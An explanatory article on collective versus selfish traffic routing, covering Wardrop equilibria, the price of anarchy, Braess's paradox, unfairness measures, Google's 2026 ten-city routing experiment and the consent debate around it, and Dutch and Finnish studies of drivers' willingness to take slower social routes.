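# Collective optimisation and individual preference in AI traffic routing and autonomous vehicles

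## Why the best route for each driver is not the best for all

Traffic routing is the choice of roads for each journey. Drivers used to choose their own routes, from habit or with a map, but navigation apps now choose for many of them. In an autonomous vehicle, the software that does the driving may also choose the route. Software that guides thousands of cars at once can be set to minimise the total travel time of everybody on the network, which no driver could do alone. But the lowest total usually requires some people to take a slower road than they could have taken, a problem much older than the software.

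### Two roads

Suppose 600 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same town every morning, and each takes either road A or road B. Road A is short and narrow, and takes 10 minutes when empty and 30 if everyone uses it. Road B is longer but wider, and takes 20 minutes when empty and 30 if everyone uses it. If a and b are the shares of drivers on each road, A takes 10 + 20a minutes and B takes 20 + 10b. The formulas come from *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025), a paper on fleets of autonomous vehicles. The times here are ten times those in the paper.

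With 300 drivers on each road, A takes 20 minutes and B takes 25, so drivers on B have a reason to try A. If drivers choose their own routes, they keep switching until both roads take equally long, which happens when 400 drivers (two thirds) use A and 200 use B. Everyone then needs 23.3 minutes, and no driver can save time by being the only one to switch. Traffic researchers call this pattern the user equilibrium.

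A planner who wanted to minimise total travel time would put 300 drivers on each road. The 600 drivers would then spend a total of 13,500 minutes on the road, compared with 14,000 at the user equilibrium. No other split gives a lower total, so this is the system optimum. The equilibrium total divided by the optimal total is the price of anarchy, a term the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou coined for the loss from leaving people uncoordinated. For these two roads it is about 1.04.

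| | User equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on A / on B | 400 / 200 | 300 / 300 |
| Minutes on A / on B | 23.3 / 23.3 | 20 / 25 |
| Average minutes | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Total minutes | 14,000 | 13,500 |

J. G. Wardrop, a British road researcher, set out both patterns in 1952. His first principle is that all routes in use take the same time and any unused route would be no faster. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, quote his second principle as "the average journey time is a minimum". They add that real city traffic is probably closer to the first pattern than the second.

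At the optimum, drivers save an average of 50 seconds, but the 300 on A save 3.3 minutes each while the 300 on B lose 1.7. Of those on B, 200 were already using it, and their journey is slower only because the planner moved another 100 cars onto their road.

A driver on B therefore has two complaints. The trip takes 1.7 minutes longer than it did on the mornings when everybody chose for themselves. It also takes five minutes longer than A would today, given what everyone else is doing, since one more car makes no noticeable difference to A. Those five minutes are the travel time sacrifice, the extra time that a route chosen for the general good takes compared with the fastest route open to the driver. Taking turns on B would remove the 1.7-minute loss, because each driver would then average 22.5 minutes over the weeks, but the sacrifice would remain, since A would still be five minutes faster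 on every B day.

*Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) defines a ratio for each complaint. "User equilibrium unfairness" is the slowest travel time any driver experiences divided by the time at equilibrium, which for the two roads is 25/23.3, or 1.07. "Loaded unfairness" is the slowest time divided by the fastest among the roads in use, which is 25/20, or 1.25. The paper proves that when all drivers share one origin and one destination, loaded unfairness is always the larger at a system optimum, unless both ratios equal one. This is because if even the fastest road in use were slower than the equilibrium time, every driver would be worse off, and the total travel time could not be the lowest possible.

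With several origins, the ordering can reverse. Su and colleagues give a case in which the optimum puts everyone from one starting point on the same direct road. These drivers all have the same travel time, but it is 50% longer than it would be at equilibrium.

The temptation to switch is probably the more awkward complaint for anyone running such a system, because drivers can act on it. Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, expected many drivers to refuse such advice for that reason. Private companies have the same problem as public authorities. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, model rival navigation platforms that each minimise only their own users' travel time. Even in this model, when a recommendation helps a platform's users as a group, one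 of them may be better off on another road.

### The delay that a driver does not feel

The equilibrium settles in the wrong place, even though every driver chooses sensibly, because drivers don't experience the delay they cause others. When one more car joins the 400 already on road A, the share a rises by 1/600, which slows A by 20/600 of a minute, or two seconds. Nobody notices two seconds, but across 400 drivers the delay adds up to 800 seconds, or about 13.3 minutes. The driver of the extra car experiences only the 23.3 minutes of their own trip.

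Economists call such a cost an externality: in traffic, it is the delay that one driver's choice imposes on others and that the driver does not bear. Adding it to the driver's own time gives the marginal social cost of using the road,

t + x·t′

where t is the travel time, x is the amount of traffic on the road, and t′ is the rate at which the travel time rises as traffic is added. For road A this comes to (10 + 20a) + 20a, or 10 + 40a. For road B it is 20 + 20b.

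At the user equilibrium, the marginal social cost is 36.7 minutes on A and 26.7 on B. Moving one driver from A to B doesn't change that driver's travel time, since both roads take 23.3 minutes, but it saves the other drivers a net total of 10 minutes. A planner should therefore keep moving drivers to B until the marginal social costs are equal. This happens at the even split, where both are 30 minutes. Each driver on A then travels for 20 minutes and adds a total of 10 minutes to other drivers' journeys, while each driver on B travels for 25 minutes and adds 5.

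By the same calculation, the first driver to leave the optimum by switching from B to A saves five minutes and delays the others by five minutes in total, so total travel time hardly changes. Each further switch saves the driver less and delays the others more. Once a hundred have switched, one more driver would save nothing by switching and would delay the others by ten minutes in total. This makes switching hard to argue against case by case, because the early switchers can correctly say that they caused no more delay than they saved.

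*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes the term x·t′ as the "conscientious" part of the cost. If drivers counted it as their own but otherwise stayed selfish, their choices would produce the system optimum. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten noticed this in the 1950s, and it is the reasoning behind tolls that charge each driver for the delay they impose on others.

The conflict depends on how much traffic there is and how the roads differ. With 150 drivers or fewer, selfish drivers would all choose A, and a planner would send them all there too. Between 150 and 300, selfish drivers would still all choose A, but a planner would send a few to B. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the two patterns coincide at any level of traffic if each road's travel time is strictly proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part. The externality on every road then equals the driver's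 own time, so a driver who ignores it still ranks the roads correctly. Real roads do have a fixed part, because driving their length takes time even when they are empty.

### How large the gap can be

All two-road examples derive from one that the economist Arthur Pigou published in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013), he used it to argue, mistakenly, that industries with diminishing returns produce too much unless the state taxes them, but it became the starting point for the analysis of congestion.

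The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden gives the modern version in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (2007). Drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Selfish drivers all pick the second road because it is never slower, and the trip takes each of them an hour. If a planner sends half of them down the first road, those drivers still take an hour, but the other half take 30 minutes. The average falls from 60 minutes to 45, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

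Nobody in Pigou's example ends up worse off than at equilibrium. The drivers on the long road have lost nothing, although each of them could halve the trip by switching. But coordination can make some drivers worse off, as a small change to the example shows. In *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, Roughgarden makes the constant road almost twice as slow as the congested one at its worst, so that it takes, for example, 114 minutes instead of 60. The optimum now puts one driver in twenty on the constant road. The other nineteen get home in 57 minutes instead of an hour, and the average over all twenty drops by nine seconds. Roughgarden calls the drivers on the slow road martyrs, which seems apt. Hardly anyone would defend this result, although it minimises total travel time.

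In Braess's paradox, which the German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968, selfish routing leaves every driver worse off. Two routes lead from start to finish. Each has one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. The stretch that slows with traffic comes first on the upper route and last on the lower route. Drivers split evenly, so each trip takes an hour and a half.

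Now a new link joins the midpoints of the two routes and takes no time to cross. A driver can take the congestible stretch of the upper route, cross over, and finish on the congestible stretch of the lower one. Neither of those stretches ever takes more than an hour, so this is never slower than the old routes, and it is faster whenever anybody is still using them. Every driver therefore crosses over, both congestible stretches fill up, and the trip takes two hours, half an hour longer than before the link was built.

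The best pattern on the enlarged network is still the old one, with nobody on the link, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3. This is a social dilemma: each person gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The two-road example is not a social dilemma, at least when the same people drive on B every day, because those people do better if cooperation fails. Braess's network also shows a limit of the loaded measure of unfairness, which compares only the roads in use. At the optimum everyone takes an hour and a half, so the ratio is 1, yet any driver could arrive in an hour by using the empty link.

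Both examples give 4/3, the highest price of anarchy possible when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this limit holds for any network, however large or complex. Their proof involves sending the traffic in two halves, which the example of the 600 drivers can illustrate.

1. Halve the equilibrium, leaving 200 cars on A and 100 on B. With straight-line delays, the marginal social cost on each road at half the traffic equals the travel time at full traffic, 23.3 minutes. The two roads therefore have equal marginal social costs, which makes this the optimal way to route 300 drivers.
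2. These 300 drivers spend at least a quarter of the 14,000 equilibrium minutes. There are half as many of them, and each trip takes at least half as long as before, since the part that depends on traffic has halved and the fixed part has not shrunk. A quarter is 3,500 minutes. (The true figure is 5,500.)
3. Adding the other 300 drivers costs at least 23.3 minutes apiece, because marginal costs only go up as traffic grows. That is another 7,000 minutes.

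No planner can therefore get below 10,500 minutes, three quarters of the equilibrium total. The actual optimum, 13,500, is well above that floor.

Assuming that delay grows in a straight line with traffic can understate how much a selfish driver ignores. Transport engineers commonly use a curve in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. In the version that Su and colleagues use for their simulations, a road at its rated capacity takes 15 per cent longer to travel than an empty one, and a road with twice that traffic takes 3.4 times as long. With straight-line delays, the externality (the extra time a driver imposes on others) is at most equal to the driver's own travel time, so a selfish driver ignores at most half of the marginal social cost. With fourth-power delays, the externality can reach four times the driver's own time, and the ignored share can reach four fifths.

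In the optimum for Pigou's example with a fourth-power road, a third of the drivers take the hour-long road and the rest finish in 12 minutes. The price of anarchy is about 2.15, which Roughgarden shows is the maximum for fourth-power curves on any network. This maximum grows without limit as the curves get steeper.

Unfairness also grows with the steepness of the delay functions. Building on Roughgarden's earlier result, Su and colleagues show that the worst possible unfairness ratio at an optimum is 2 for straight-line delays and 5 for fourth-power delays, by either of the two measures described above. So in the networks where coordination could save the most time, it may also be hardest to justify to drivers assigned slower routes.

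All these figures are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the saving in an actual city, which depends on its roads and how full they are. Correa and colleagues saw the 4/3 bound as good news for selfish routing. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a reassuring theorem for curves of any steepness: selfish drivers spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would under the best possible plan. For a road authority, this means that doubling the traffic adds at least as much total travel time as leaving the drivers uncoordinated.

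### Minutes are a stand-in

Everything so far assumes that drivers care only about arriving as soon as possible. Wardrop recognised that the state of the roads and the comfort of driving would also influence them, but he left these factors out because they were hard to allow for.

Predictability may be the most important omission. One road might take 20 minutes every day, while another takes 12 minutes on half the days and 28 on the rest. Both average 20 minutes, but a commuter who must not be late has to allow 28 for the second. Jamróz and colleagues treat this unpredictability as a disadvantage for drivers. They describe routing schemes under which travel times on a road cluster around two values, one near free flow and one in heavy congestion. Even if the average stays the same, people who drive themselves would have to leave much earlier to arrive on time on most days.

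People also value travel time differently depending on how they spend it. Jamróz and colleagues multiply each driver's time in an automated car by a personal factor to compare it with time at the wheel. For someone whose factor is 0.8, perhaps because they can read on the way, 25 minutes on road B in an automated car are no worse than 20 minutes of driving on road A, so taking road B is no longer a sacrifice. Someone who dislikes being driven by software has a factor above one, and their sacrifice is larger than the difference in minutes. Other people will accept a few extra minutes to take a road they know or avoid a junction that frightens them. A planner who looks only at travel times will think some of these people are making a mistake.

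People may also care about fairness, even when they are not the ones who lose. Fairness depends on which drivers use each road, as well as how many. Su and colleagues put two copies of Pigou's example end to end, so that every driver chooses twice between the long road and the quick one. Total travel time is lowest when half the traffic is on each road in both places. A planner can achieve that by sending the same half down the long road twice, so that they need two hours and the others need one. Or everyone can take each road once and need an hour and a half. Total travel time is the same either way, so minimising it gives no reason to prefer the equal version.

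They also propose comparing the average driver with the luckiest, instead of the unluckiest with the luckiest, because one outlier can dominate a worst-case measure. On the two roads, this lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 1.125. Whether it is the better measure depends on how much one cares about the outlier, and the objection about martyrs is entirely about how that driver is treated.

A collective aim can conflict with an individual's interests in three ways. The first, and the easiest to quantify, is the choice of route. The second is driving style. A car that leaves a generous gap and lets others merge may help the traffic around it but delay its own passengers a little. The third is physical risk, since a vehicle that minimises total harm might have to endanger its passengers to spare a larger number of people outside.

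## How much time collective routing can save

The bounds on the price of anarchy don't establish how much time collective routing could save in an actual city. Before 2026, estimates came mostly from computer models, in which the most it could save was a few minutes per trip. Google has since tried a mild form of collective routing on real roads in ten American cities. The trial saved far less time than the models' maximum, but it also required very little sacrifice from the drivers it redirected.

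### Estimates for five cities

To estimate the price of anarchy for a city, researchers need to know its roads, how each road slows down as it fills, and where people are driving. Travel surveys are expensive and infrequent, so Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, used mobile phone records instead. From at least three weeks of records per city, they inferred where the phones' owners lived and worked, and scaled the trips up to the whole city's morning rush hour. They then placed these trips on a public road map and calculated the user equilibrium and the system optimum.

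| Average minutes per trip | Rio de Janeiro | San Francisco Bay Area | Boston | Lisbon | Porto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty roads | 20.6 | 21.1 | 19.3 | 22.4 | 15.3 |
| User equilibrium | 34.7 | 33.6 | 27.5 | 30.4 | 19.3 |
| System optimum | 32.1 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 28.3 | 18.2 |
| Possible saving | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Price of anarchy | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.06 |

The price of anarchy is slightly above the 1.04 in the two-road example and well below the worst cases of 4/3 and 2.15. Perfect coordination would shorten the average trip by 5 to 8%.

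Even the best possible routing would leave most of the delay in place. In Rio, the average trip takes 14.1 minutes longer than it would on empty roads, and optimal routing would save only 2.6 minutes. Across the five cities, Çolak and colleagues attribute 15 to 30% of the time lost in congestion to selfish routing. The rest comes from the number of cars, which routing can't change. Congestion rises with the ratio of the distance all vehicles want to cover in an hour to the distance the roads could carry at full capacity, which ranges from 0.09 in Porto to 0.21 in the Bay Area. The researchers also cite an earlier finding that a targeted 1% cut in demand can shorten travel times by 18%, more than rerouting could achieve in any of the five cities.

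To check their model, they compared its travel times with those of an online map service for the 2,000 most heavily travelled commutes in each city. The model's times were too long overall. They take this as a sign that real drivers are somewhere between the user equilibrium and the system optimum, in which case the remaining gain is smaller than the table suggests. But the comparison is weak evidence about how selfishly people drive, because a model can overestimate travel times for other reasons, such as counting too many cars, and the map service's times were themselves estimates.

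At the optimum, more drivers gain than lose, and tens of thousands of vehicles save ten minutes, but the average driver saves between one and three minutes. Weather, events and traffic lights already change travel times by more than that, so most people wouldn't notice the improvement. This could make collective routing hard to defend politically.

It isn't necessary to go all the way to the optimum, however. Çolak and colleagues also calculate what happens if drivers count only part of the delay they impose on others. Each road then has the cost

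t + λ·x·t′

which is the marginal social cost with the externality scaled by λ, the weight on the social good. A weight of 0 produces the user equilibrium and a weight of 1 the system optimum. For the 600 drivers on the two roads, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on the social good | Drivers on A / on B | Minutes on A / on B | Travel time sacrifice on B | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
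| 0 | 400 / 200 | 23.3 / 23.3 | none | 0% |
| 0.1 | 382 / 218 | 22.7 / 23.6 | 0.9 minutes | 33% |
| 0.2 | 367 / 233 | 22.2 / 23.9 | 1.7 minutes | 56% |
| 0.5 | 333 / 267 | 21.1 / 24.4 | 3.3 minutes | 89% |
| 1 | 300 / 300 | 20.0 / 25.0 | 5.0 minutes | 100% |

A weight of 0.5 achieves almost nine tenths of the saving because the first drivers to move from A to B make the most difference. A driver on B gives up 3.3 minutes instead of 5.

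In all five cities, small weights produce a disproportionate share of the saving, especially in Rio and the Bay Area, the two most congested. In a small example network from Çolak and colleagues, a weight of 0.1 produces about 40% of the saving and a weight of 0.2 about 60%. A planner can therefore stop well short of the optimum and still get much of the benefit without the largest sacrifices.

### What ordinary navigation apps do to traffic

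The equilibrium figures assume that every driver already knows the fastest route. Without an app many people don't, so some of the time they lose comes from poor information rather than selfishness. Google researchers estimated this loss by simulating traffic in Salt Lake City. In the simulation, Google Maps users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time. Those whose route the app changed saved 12.5%, which implies that they were about half of all users. The simulation used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected larger savings once congestion returned.

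A saving of 6.5% is about as much as perfect coordination would add in the five cities, but this figure covers only app users. A driver whom the app moves to a quieter road saves time but slows down the drivers already there.

The problem grows with the number of users, because an app that calculates each route separately tends to send similar drivers the same way. Suppose all 600 drivers consult one app, which last measured 20 minutes on road A and 25 on road B. If it sends everyone to A, the trip takes 30 minutes while B is empty. Real apps update too often to cause such an extreme imbalance, but simulations of three cities found a milder version. When a large share of vehicles followed a navigation service, traffic concentrated on considerably fewer roads, in every city and with every service simulated. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns'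 streets* describes a similar 2018 result from the University of California, Berkeley. When 20% of drivers in a traffic jam followed an app's suggestions, that was enough to create new jams, both further along the main road and on the alternative routes.

Navigation apps seem to push traffic towards the user equilibrium on real roads too. In Los Angeles, traffic on one exit ramp of the I-210 freeway tripled between 2014 and 2017, probably because of the apps. Between Pasadena and Azusa, travel times on the freeway and on some routes through local streets became equal, as Wardrop's first principle predicts for drivers who know all their options.

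This helps drivers who used to guess, but it can be miserable for people who live along the alternative routes. In 2017, apps sent so many cars through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. Total travel time is a poor measure of this harm because it doesn't include the time people spend stuck at home.

### Google's experiment in ten cities

In June 2026, *Nature Cities* published the first large trial of collective routing by a navigation app, run by Google researchers and academic colleagues. According to *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), the team altered Google Maps' recommendations for six months in Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Philadelphia, Salt Lake City, San Francisco and Seattle.

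In each city they chose about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or especially dense traffic at peak times. They then made the app score these segments less favourably when it compared routes. If a driver's usual route went through one of them, the app now recommended another route if one took a similar time and used similar types of road.

In the two-road example, adding five minutes to A in the app's calculation would produce the system optimum, because A's 20 minutes would then count as 25, the same as B's. Adding 36 seconds would move just 12 of the 600 drivers, or 2%. Google's intervention was about as small, changing the recommendation for under 2% of the trips it observed. The share of drivers who took a different road was presumably smaller, since they could ignore the advice.

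Testing such a change by altering a random selection of trips and comparing them with the rest would give a misleading answer, because the trips affect one another. After 12 drivers move from A to B, a trip on B takes 23.5 minutes and a trip on A takes 22.9. Comparing the 12 with the drivers still on A would make the new routing appear to lengthen a trip by 36 seconds. But the drivers on A are faster only because the 12 have left, and the average for all 600 has fallen by 11 seconds.

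Google therefore switched whole cities at a time, alternating between treatment and control days. On treatment days, the altered routing applied to every trip that would have included one of the chosen segments, and on control days the app worked as usual. Statisticians call this a switchback design, and it let each city serve as its own comparison. Because a week has an odd number of days, alternating also gives both groups about the same number of each day of the week.

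In this design, a treatment day can influence the day after it. Someone who discovers a pleasant alternative route on Tuesday may take it again on Wednesday, when the app is back to normal. The control days are then too similar to the treatment days, so the measured effect is too small.

A change of 2% is hard to detect even with a good design, because traffic varies with the weather and accidents. The team used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects for all cities and hours of the day together. If the data for one city at 8 a.m. are noisy, the model pulls that estimate towards the pattern in the other hours and cities. This makes good use of limited data, but it can make cities look more alike than they are. The model produces a range of plausible values for each effect, and Google's main figures are medians.

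### What changed on the roads

On the targeted segments, speeds rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption fell by 0.5 to 1%. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% during the morning and afternoon peaks. Arora and Kreidieh call the improvements statistically significant, although the estimates for the wider set of roads were less precise.

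The smaller figure is more important. Diverting traffic from a road can speed up that road, so routing has a collective benefit only if the time saved on the targeted roads exceeds the time lost on the others.

According to *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach* (2026), an article on the Polish motoring site Interia Motoryzacja, speeds on the targeted roads rose by about 4.6% in Los Angeles and 3.3% in Atlanta. In San Francisco, Google diverted some drivers from the US 101 highway to I-280. Drivers who stayed on the 101 saved tens of seconds, while those who were diverted lost almost no time. In Atlanta, Google moved traffic off the central highway and spread it over many roads around the edge of the region, each of which received only a few more cars.

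A few cars can matter this much because delay grows faster than traffic. Suppose two roads each take 10 minutes when empty, and one is at its rated capacity while the other is at half. On the fourth-power curve that transport engineers use, an extra car delays the other drivers by six minutes in total on the fuller road and by about 22 seconds on the other. Michael Manville, a UCLA professor of urban planning who had no part in the study, made a similar point to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site. In the extracts in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), he expects a "not gigantic but noticeable result" from diverting a few vehicles when a busy road is close to a long delay.

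News reports also give a 0.7% reduction in travel time, but they differ on what the figure covers. Interia Motoryzacja applies it to whole trips, while Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, applies it to the cars in the congested areas. On a half-hour drive, 0.7% is about 13 seconds.

The two-road example gives similar numbers. When 12 of the 600 drivers (2%) move to B, speeds on A rise by 1.7% and the average trip takes 0.8% less time, which is almost a quarter of the possible saving. The match is partly luck, because nobody fitted the example to a real city, and Google's 2% is a share of all observed trips, many of which had no reason to go near a targeted segment.

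Google's experiment and the earlier estimates both cover Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area. Çolak and colleagues' figures imply a maximum saving of 4.7% for Boston and 7.7% for the Bay Area. If 0.7% is the right figure for whole trips, Google achieved roughly a tenth to a seventh of the modelled maximum. The comparison is rough because the model covers commuters in the morning peak, while Google's 0.7% is an average over ten cities.

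Estimates of the environmental benefit also differ. Arora and Kreidieh write that each city could save thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. SFGATE put the saving at about 1,000 tonnes a year, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study at UC Berkeley, told SFGATE that this was small but would add up over time.

### What the experiment did not test

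Google deliberately chose alternative routes that took about as long as the usual ones. The results therefore don't show how drivers would respond to routes that took five minutes longer, which many more of them might refuse.

Google also did not try to reach the system optimum, which would require setting a cost for every road according to its externality and adjusting it as traffic changed. The experiment raised the cost of only about 100 segments per city. It showed that some saving is available, but a stronger intervention could save much more, or its returns could diminish as the alternative roads fill up.

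The most serious gap may be that drivers had no time to adapt, because the altered routing disappeared every other day. Suppose the app guides only the 12 drivers it moves to B, and everyone else chooses freely. A is now 36 seconds faster than B, so the 200 people already on B have a reason to switch. Once 12 of them do, both roads take 23.3 minutes again and the whole gain is gone. On these two roads, an app would have to guide more than 200 drivers, a third of the total, to make a lasting difference. In a real city the loss would probably be partial, since people are slow to change their habits and many never compare routes, but an experiment that alternates from day to day can't measure it.

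Faster roads may also attract new traffic, an effect known as induced demand. People who used to take the train, travel at another time or stay at home start driving, and congestion rises back towards its old level. This is a common objection to widening highways. Streetsblog's *Study* (2021), an article from an outlet that campaigns for alternatives to the car, reports research in which attempts to save time by making driving more convenient led to slower trips for everyone.

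In the example with 600 drivers, if the shorter trips under the optimal split attract about 67 more drivers, an increase of 11%, the average trip rises from 22.5 minutes back to 23.3, even if a planner continues to route everyone optimally. The new drivers presumably value their trips, so the routing still has some benefit. But more cars now spend as long on the road as before, on average, so the routing probably harms the environment instead of helping it.

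Bayen said the intervention was kept small to avoid induced demand. "You cannot be too successful," he told SFGATE, because more people would start driving. The aim was to make improvements that add up across a city without anyone noticing them. This works if people respond only to changes they can perceive. If demand rises gradually with average speeds, keeping the improvements small limits the extra trips but doesn't prevent them. Keeping improvements unnoticeable also limits what this kind of routing can achieve, since it can't do much about a traffic jam.

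### What drivers and cities were told

Arora and Kreidieh don't mention notifying drivers or city authorities. SFGATE asked Google whether it had informed either group, and according to Slashdot, Google declined to comment. Roepel points out that drivers could still select another route in the app. But unless Google told them, they could not have known that the recommended route served a different purpose on treatment days.

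The press reaction ran from August to October 2026, and much of it concerned this point rather than the size of the effect. *Google* (Koumpouras, 2026), on the Greek site Techmaniacs, was favourable and stressed that people who use no navigation app would also benefit. Six days later, the conservative American site RedState published *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (Smith, 2026). *Googlova navigacija vas nalašč pelje po počasnejši poti* (Monitor, 2026), in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, compared Google to a silicon god that had chosen whom to sacrifice. In online discussions, some people asked whether an ethics board had reviewed the experiment, while others thought the risk was low because the alternative routes took about as long.

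"Sacrifice" is a strong word for being sent onto a slightly different highway with, at most, a small delay. But critics' complaint that Google made the choice would be the same if there were no delay, and Google declined to comment, so they got no answer to it.

Some of the coverage also confused the experiment with what Google Maps normally does. Roepel presents the experiment as the reason the app sometimes suggests a longer route, although she also calls it a one-off test. Interia Motoryzacja explains that the app usually suggests a longer route because it is faster, avoiding a jam or roadworks. Arora and Kreidieh write that the leading navigation products do not yet optimise traffic across a whole system.

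Bayen told SFGATE that city officials could use the findings to reduce congestion on a larger scale. TuttoAndroid's *Google Maps testa un nuovo approccio per la navigazione che cambia tutto* (2026), an Italian report on the experiment, suggests that Google wants to provide traffic management to governments.

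## Whether drivers take a slower route when asked

Google's detours add almost no time to drivers' trips. A planner who wanted more of the possible saving would have to send some drivers down noticeably slower roads, and would need to know how many would agree to take them. Since 2014, a few groups of researchers, mostly in the Netherlands, have openly asked drivers to do this. They recommend a social route, which helps traffic or the city as a whole but takes the driver longer, and measure the compliance rate, the share of recommendations that drivers follow. Some of the studies record stated choice, which is what people say in a survey they would do, and the rest record revealed choice, which is what researchers observe them doing.

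### Five weeks of commuting in Enschede

In early 2017, researchers recruited 28 people who drove to work at a business park or university in Enschede, the Netherlands. On working days for five weeks, an app sent each of them route advice 15 minutes before they normally left home. It advised their usual route three days a week and, to ease congestion, a detour that took two to seven minutes longer on the other two. The researchers limited the detours to two days a week so that nobody would feel they were always the one making the sacrifice.

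The drivers took the detour on 31% of the 116 occasions when the app advised it and they had read the message in time, or about 36 trips. They took their usual route on 88% of the 153 occasions when the app advised that. As a rough control, this means they left their usual route at most 12% of the time on ordinary days, so the message probably accounts for most of the 31%.

The same researchers had surveyed 211 people about an imaginary 28-minute commute with an alternative that took three or seven minutes longer. In the answers that match the field experiment's conditions, 57% accepted the social route, compared with 31% in the experiment itself. These figures come from different people, so they don't show that nearly half of those who promise to help fail to do so. At least a month before the experiment began, 22 of its 28 drivers had said what they would do on their own commute, and 41%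 of them chose the detour. In a group this small, the difference between 41% and 31% could easily be chance. Much of the gap between 57% and 31% may therefore come from asking about an imaginary trip, on which it is easy to be generous.

Each driver's answer only roughly predicted their behaviour. The nine drivers who had said they would take the detour did so 56% of the time. The 13 who had said they wouldn't took it 17% of the time, and eight of them took it at least once.

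### Why almost everyone said yes in Helsinki and Amsterdam

Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, found a much wider gap between what drivers said and what they did. They surveyed 66 people in 2021, 44 in Helsinki and 22 in Amsterdam, and offered them a navigation app that showed a social route beside the fastest one. In every survey scenario, at least 93% said they would take the social route, but drivers using the app took it on only 47% of trips in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam.

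The Amsterdam figure is very weak evidence because it is based on only 29 route requests from eight people. Drivers there complied with 75% of the requests to take routes that avoided schools, apparently three trips out of four. Helsinki's rate is more reliable because it is based on 423 requests from 28 people.

The survey figure is so high because of the question. In Enschede, people accepted or refused a detour of a given length. Vosough and Roncoli asked for the most time a person would give up on a 20-minute trip: nothing, up to two minutes, up to five or up to eight. They counted every answer except "nothing" as compliance. What they measured is better described as tolerance, the largest travel time sacrifice a driver accepts without changing route. Adding up their answers gives the share of people who would accept a detour of each length, here for routes that keep traffic out of residential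 areas:

| Message with the advice | Would accept 2 minutes | Would accept 5 minutes | Would accept 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the social route | 98% | 48% | 6% |
| Same, and 50% of other drivers comply | 97% | 61% | 8% |
| Same, and 70% comply | 95% | 59% | 11% |
| Same, and 90% comply | 95% | 65% | 15% |
| Benefits, and points worth €2 | 98% | 78% | 30% |
| Benefits, and €1 in cash | 98% | 83% | 33% |

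With the first message, 48% of respondents accepted a five-minute detour. That is not far from the 57% in Enschede who accepted detours of three or seven minutes, so the two surveys roughly agree when the question is the same.

In the two-road example, road B also adds five minutes to a 20-minute trip at the system optimum. The planner needs half the drivers to take B, and about half of the people surveyed said they would accept such a detour. The share would probably be lower on real trips. Vosough and Roncoli found that 57 to 60% of the app's users took detours that added no more than 10% to the trip, compared with the 98% who had said they would accept that much.

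The app's users were also helping different people than the drivers in Enschede were. Their detours kept cars away from homes and schools and were not meant to speed up traffic. The banners had texts such as "Keep children safe. Take this route." A city that wanted shorter travel times would be asking some drivers to take longer so that others could save time, and some people may find that a weaker reason to accept a detour.

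### How compliance falls with every extra minute

In all the surveys, compliance falls steeply as the detour gets longer. *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, a 2021 survey by Mariotte and colleagues, used route choices on a real network, with detours that took up to 50% longer than the fastest route. Vosough and Roncoli report that about 80% complied when the social route took 10% longer, and that compliance then fell almost linearly before dropping sharply once the extra time passed 30%. Road B, at 25% longer than A, would be just below that threshold.

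They also describe a 2018 study by Ringhand and Vollrath, in which drivers could wait at a traffic light or take a route without one. When the other route took no longer, 60% of drivers followed advice to take it, but only 20% did when it took longer by the full length of the red phase. Two in five drivers refused the other route even when it took no longer, so some refusals have nothing to do with time.

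Szep, van den Berg and colleagues (2023), in *Give and take*, can put a price on the minutes relative to other features of a scheme. They asked 786 car commuters from a representative Dutch panel whether they would join a scheme that sometimes sent them on a slower route. Each person judged 16 versions of the scheme. For one that asks for three extra minutes on two days out of ten, and that 80% of other drivers have joined, the statistical model they fitted predicts that 75% would join. Changing one feature at a time gives these results:

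| Scheme | Predicted to join |
|---|---|
| 3 extra minutes, 2 days in 10, 80% of others taking part | 75% |
| 7 minutes instead of 3 | 50% |
| 4 days instead of 2 | 65% |
| 20% of others taking part instead of 80% | 69% |
| All three changes | 31% |

The extra minutes per trip matter most to whether drivers accept a slower route. Doubling the number of days on which they are asked to detour doubles their total extra travel time, but it puts off far fewer people than making each detour a little more than twice as long. A planner who can choose would do better to ask for frequent short detours than occasional long ones.

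Respondents also learned that their taking part would save everyone either 40 or 75 minutes over the ten days. Which figure they saw made no detectable difference to their answers, although they did respond to their own loss. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on people weighing their own loss against the general gain.

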